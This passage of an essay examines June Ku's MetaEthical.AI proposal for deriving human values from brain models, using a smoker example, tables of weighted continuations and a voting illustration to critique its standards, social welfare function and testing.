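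- **Coherence.** Her degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability and fit her own causal beliefs. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she will fall ill, she shouldn't be 95% sure that she won't.
- **Instrumental rationality.** She should choose what serves her aims, both in deciding what to do and in deciding what to value.
- **Ambition.** The algorithm should explain as much as possible of what the brain does.

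The introduction describes this stage as maximising charity. Lewis's first version of charity mentioned what people *ought* to believe and desire, whereas Ku's standards use only probability and how well actions match aims, which a programmer can state without normative words. They also demand less than Lewis did, because they allow the smoker a basic desire to be ill, as long as the smoker acts sensibly on it.

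The standards supply some of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. The next table applies the standards to five accounts of the smoker that predict the same behaviour.

| Account of the smoker | What counts against it |
|---|---|
| She wants nothing and smokes from habit | Ambition, because her desires explain nothing |
| She always does what serves her aims worst | Instrumental rationality |
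| Her only aim is to do exactly what she does | Compression, because her aim must list everything she does |
| She wants to stop but is short-sighted | Instrumental rationality |
| She likes smoking and acts accordingly | Nothing so far |

The complete reversal of her preferences therefore scores badly. In a subtler reversal, she wants to avoid smoke and believes that lighting a cigarette keeps it away. Her choices are then rational, but she sees smoke every time she lights up, so this belief would be hard to reconcile with her other beliefs.

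The third account is harder to exclude. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it is at most slightly longer than the shortest account that fits the policy, so compressing behaviour isn't enough to rule it out. Ku asks for compression of the brain's workings, which should favour an account that also explains what the sight cell does. This seems promising, but whether it works depends on how much the score penalises a complicated translation, since complexity removed from the algorithm can reappear in the translation.

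The fourth and fifth rows matter most for the smoker. A preference for rational accounts counts against treating her smoking as a mistake, so an AI that stopped at this step would buy her cigarettes.

### Deciding what to value

Ku avoids that result with higher-order utility functions. While an ordinary utility function ranks possible outcomes, a higher-order one ranks ways of valuing and deciding, so it guides a person when she is deciding what to care about.

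The toy brain can be extended to include a criterion for deciding what to value. Suppose it has a dial that sets how strongly the sight cell drives the hand cell. In the decision algorithm, the dial's setting is the strength of the smoker's desire to smoke. Other cells turn the dial down whenever she remembers her doctor's warning, and craving turns it up again. The AI might best explain the turning down as a decision about what to value, made by a criterion such as "don't want what will probably make you ill". The contented smoker has no such cells, and when she remembers the warning, she only prepares a polite reply.

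If craving always turned the dial up before the first woman reached a packet, the two women might act alike in every situation. Their decision algorithms would still differ, so the definition passes the behaviour test.

Ku tells the AI how to identify people's criteria, but not what they are. Ku suspects that most people's criteria amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and particular judgements, but this guess isn't part of the program.

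In earlier work, Ku tried having the AI read off criteria like the smoker's and apply them directly, but gave this up after concluding that brains are too messy. In the final version, the AI simulates every possible continuation of a person, meaning every way her life and thinking might go from here, and combines the values she ends up with. It weights each continuation by how well her decisions about what to value satisfy her own higher-order criteria (which Ku calls optimality), how little her values have changed for unrelated reasons (agential identity), and how likely the continuation is.

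Here are three ways the smoker's next year might go. The numbers are invented, and multiplying them is only the simplest way to combine them.

| Continuation | Optimality | Agential identity | Likelihood | Weight | She ends up valuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the warning through | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | Going without |
| She never reconsiders | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.126 | Smoking |
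| A head injury changes her character | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | Smoking |

Going without wins by 0.162 to 0.131. But suppose she has a busy year ahead, so the chance that she thinks the warning through falls to 0.1 and the chance that she never reconsiders rises to 0.8. Smoking then wins by 0.149 to 0.081. It would be strange if being busy could change what is good by her own standards. Ku could avoid this by making the weight rise more steeply with optimality. If we square the optimality scores, going without wins again, by 0.073 to 0.031. But somebody still has to decide how steeply the weight should rise, and nothing in the smoker's brain obviously determines that.

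### Telling a distortion from a value

Agential identity depends on distinguishing legitimate changes in someone's values from distortions of them. A commenter on the outline asked how Ku draws this distinction, since one person's bias may be another person's taste. The commenter added that much of the difference between people comes from their distortions, so if the AI removed them all, it might find the same values in everyone.

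Ku replied that a distortion is any change in value that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria. Ku expects noise, biases and mere associations to be examples, but the definition doesn't mention them. A criterion that the person ends up rejecting isn't a distortion, and Ku compares it to a reason that other reasons outweigh. Ku doubts that any norms apply to all agents, but expects people's criteria to overlap greatly because of their shared evolution. Some differences would come from upbringing and surroundings. Even two people with the same criterion could keep different values if the criterion takes account of what each already cares about.

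This definition contains no normative word, which improves on an unexplained contrast between bias and taste. But it may count too many changes as distortions. Suppose that in one continuation the smoker gets to know a new neighbour and comes to love him. She didn't decide to love him by any criterion, so her new love seems to be a distortion, like a craving she picked up from advertisements. Ku could answer that most people have a criterion that welcomes such attachments but not cravings. Perhaps they do, but then the AI has to find criteria that people have never put into words. If it can't find this one, it will give less weight to continuations in which she makes friends.

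### Whether content depends on the environment

The AI has so far described the smoker's values in her brain's own terms. It has to work out what those terms refer to in the world before it can act on her values or compare them with anyone else's.

Ku begins with sense data, which refer only to their own occurrence. The activity of the sight cell, for instance, means only that this activity is happening. More complicated thoughts combine sense data by logic and causation. If the smoker expects the sight of the packet and the smell of tobacco to disappear together when someone takes the packet away, the AI can attribute to her the thought of *whatever causes this sight and that smell*, which in her world is a box of cigarettes.

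After Ku gave a talk on the project in 2021, a commenter objected that one can't find out what a system wants by looking only inside it. In some thermostats, a metal strip bends with the temperature and opens or closes a switch. If the switch controls a heater, the thermostat may keep the room warm, but the same thermostat wired to an air conditioner would do something quite different. Its aim therefore seems to depend on the wiring outside it. Similarly, the commenter argued, a new superintelligence might draw different conclusions about human values from brains that were basically the same. If it first came across a human whose brain someone was stimulating for pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first met humans in the environment in which they evolved, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy babies.

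Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states. On this view, the thermostat has no aim concerning the room, whichever machine we attach to it. Thoughts about external things require a brain that reasons about causes, so that attributing the thought "the cause of this sensory state" explains its workings better than attributing just "this sensory state". Ku also distinguishes a term's referent from its intension, which is roughly a function that gives the referent in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to exactly the same animals but differ in meaning. Unlike the referent, which depends on the environment, the intension depends only on the person.

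This reply handles the stimulated brain fairly well. If the person still thinks of food as whatever fills her stomach and of her children as particular people outside her, the AI should find those thoughts in either environment. The reply is weaker for someone whose surroundings have deceived her all her life. If a computer had generated everything the smoker ever saw of her daughter, "whatever causes these sights" might refer to a piece of software. An AI that protected the software might then satisfy her description but miss what she cares about.

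### For whom is an explanation better?

The commenter replied that the main worry was different, and explained it using Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the state of every particle and can calculate what will happen next. The demon can predict which button someone will press without referring to her beliefs and desires, and it can also predict details of her brain that no psychologist could. Ku says that attributing a certain thought gives a *better* explanation, but the commenter asked for whom it is better, since the demon already has a perfect explanation.

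Ku could say that compression doesn't depend on the audience, since two pages are shorter than two thousand even for a reader with unlimited time. This is true once we have chosen a language in which to measure length, but the other three standards can conflict with compression. An account on which the smoker is slightly confused might be twenty bits shorter than one on which she is perfectly coherent. The program therefore needs a rule for weighing length against coherence, and facts about her brain don't supply one.

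The purpose of the explanation also matters. Besides Chalmers, Ku draws on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs it ought to have. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later instalment in the discussion of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, contrasts this strategy with attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences. The description that predicts someone best needn't be the one an AI should act on. Ku's higher-order stage partly addresses this problem, since it uses the best description of the smoker to find her own standards and then relies on those standards.

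The commenter would want the demon to model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or desire. *Humans interpreting humans* makes an assumption that could help: one human's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about what that other person prefers. The smoker's friends mostly agree that she wants to stop, and on this assumption their agreement is evidence that she does. Ku could add the assumption as a fifth standard. The AI would then need to know what her friends believe about her before it had finished interpreting them. This isn't necessarily a vicious circle, because the AI, like Lewis's interpreter, could interpret everyone at once.

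Ku had already considered a related suggestion from the same commenter, that an AI should infer preferences from all sorts of data about people and treat those preferences as parts of our models of people. Ku accepted that a real AI would have to use such data and make approximations, but argued that it would still need an accurate concept of what it was trying to approximate.

### Combining people

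The last step is a social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking of outcomes. Ku compares it to finding a centre of gravity among those preferences. The program covers only adult human brains, so children and animals influence the result only through what adults want for them. Ku makes this moral choice before the AI has interpreted anyone.

A commenter pointed out that the compromise can depend on how finely we divide up the outcomes. To see why, suppose that we measure the distance between two rankings by counting the pairs of outcomes they put in opposite orders, and then choose the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's. Thirteen people have to decide between a park, a clinic and a library:

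| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Park | Clinic | Library |
| 4 | Clinic | Library | Park |
| 4 | Library | Park | Clinic |

Each of these rankings differs from each of the others on two pairs. The first has a total distance of 16, the other two have 18, and all other orders have higher totals, so the town builds the park. Suppose the AI instead lists "library with a red door" and "library with a green door" as separate outcomes, although nobody cares about the door. Every disagreement about the library then counts twice, so the totals become 28, 27 and 32, and the town builds the clinic.

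Ku replied that the first version of the program assumes a list of possible outcomes, perhaps from the oracle or from the AI's own model of the world. That makes the answer definite but doesn't show that the list is right. An AI could also merge outcomes that everyone regards as the same, which would deal with the doors but not with distinctions that only one person cares about.

The same exchange revealed that Ku's social welfare function ranks outcomes but doesn't measure how much better one is than another. If it ranks the park above the clinic and the clinic above the library, the AI still can't tell whether to build the clinic for certain or take a gamble with equal chances of a park and a library. An AI would face such choices constantly, because it can seldom be sure of the results of its actions. Ku called the objection a "nice catch" and said that the utility functions would have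 to rank lotteries over outcomes as well. This repair is sensible, but even if each person's ranking of lotteries were consistent enough for an AI to maximise, the combined ranking might not be.

### What Ku built and tested

The main function takes a model of the world and a set of brain models. It associates each brain with the decision algorithm it implements, then maps each brain to the values of what a comment in the code calls its "rational self". One reader of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* expected it to contain steps that nobody knows how to carry out, like this last one, and asked how many scientific breakthroughs they would require.

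Ku invited readers to name a specific function that we don't know how to compute. The only uncomputable function Ku knew of calculates Kolmogorov complexity, the measure that Armstrong and Mindermann used. No program can calculate it in every case, but Ku suggested using a finite approximation. The other functions should be computable in principle, though the time required might be "super-duper exponentially exponential".

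Ku says that, during coding, parts that had seemed straightforward often turned out to need more philosophy, and that these discoveries became rarer until only technical details remained. Ku then wrote automated tests, which found bugs, most of them minor. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on an ordinary one. By Ku's estimate, about 42% of the procedures had a test, but these were mostly the easier procedures, and the tests used simple cases.

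Ku expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor too. We have less reason to be confident of this, since the untested procedures are the harder ones. Even complete tests would show only that the code does what Ku intended, not that agential identity is the right safeguard or that the AI would find the smoker's wish to stop in a real brain.

Some readers have praised the project highly, one calling it arguably the most serious attempt to develop coherent extrapolated volition in detail. According to *formal alignment what it is and some proposals*, a formal goal appeals to some researchers because they want a goal that would lead to good results if any sufficiently capable system pursued it. A commenter there objected that MetaEthical.AI doesn't qualify because Ku describes the agent's machinery. This seems mistaken, at least about the 2019 version. The decision algorithms in that version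 belong to human brains, and Ku presents the result as a goal function that different AI systems could in principle pursue.

Ku's list of posts includes no new version of the program after the 2021 talk, but it does include a later proposal to search neural networks for concepts by their shape. Ku thought of the program as a scaffold in which someone who rejects one component could substitute a different philosophical theory. Ku hoped that any replacement would be like that of Newtonian mechanics, which is still nearly right for most purposes, rather than like that of phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things released.

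### Is a fixed theory too brittle?

Another commenter on the talk preferred Paul Christiano's version of indirect normativity, in which a simulated person thinks for as long as she likes and then writes down a goal. Christiano's version assumes much less about the nature of ethics, so there is less to get wrong. The commenter also doubted that people have fundamental norms definite enough to settle moral questions. People's moral views seem to depend heavily on the competition for status around them, and that competition may even make them want to keep further reflection from changing those views.

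Ku replied that competition for status is one of the distortions that MetaEthical.AI avoids, because it follows only changes that result from reasoning correctly from a person's own standards. Ku thinks the problem is worse for Christiano's proposal, which simulates the whole person, biases included. After a very long time in strange conditions, the simulated person might be no wiser, slightly insane, or have different values. Ku doesn't want to trust any individual's morality with so much, since even the most virtuous people in history had moral blind spots.

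This is a reasonable criticism of Christiano, but Ku's final version also simulates whole brains. Ku's AI differs by giving less weight to continuations that go wrong, so its advantage depends entirely on the weights. The reply also doesn't fully deal with people who want to freeze their views. Suppose the smoker has friends who smoke and despise anyone who worries about health, and she has come to want never to reconsider. This is a higher-order desire, and if the AI counts it among her criteria, the continuations in which she thinks through the doctor's warning will score badly on optimality. To ignore this desire, the AI would need to find a deeper criterion of hers that counts against it, and she may not have one.

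Ku agreed that a fixed theory might be brittle and proposed several checks. The AI could use its method for finding the content of thoughts to test whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. Ideally, the program could also revise its own theory, so that an adequate starting theory would eventually lead to the correct one. People could have the AI show its reasoning, and could judge its solutions to unrelated philosophical problems.

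*Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* compares metaethics with cryptography, which suggests that nobody should rely on a new theory until it has been extensively reviewed and there is a consensus that it is probably sound. MetaEthical.AI is a long way from that, and Ku, who was working alone, asked for more people to examine it. Its precision should help them, because a critic can point to a particular function and ask whether it is right. They would also need a way to judge the answer without relying on the program, because if its rules for interpreting brains are wrong, the AI may also misinterpret our concept of "ought" and then report that the concept matches the theory.
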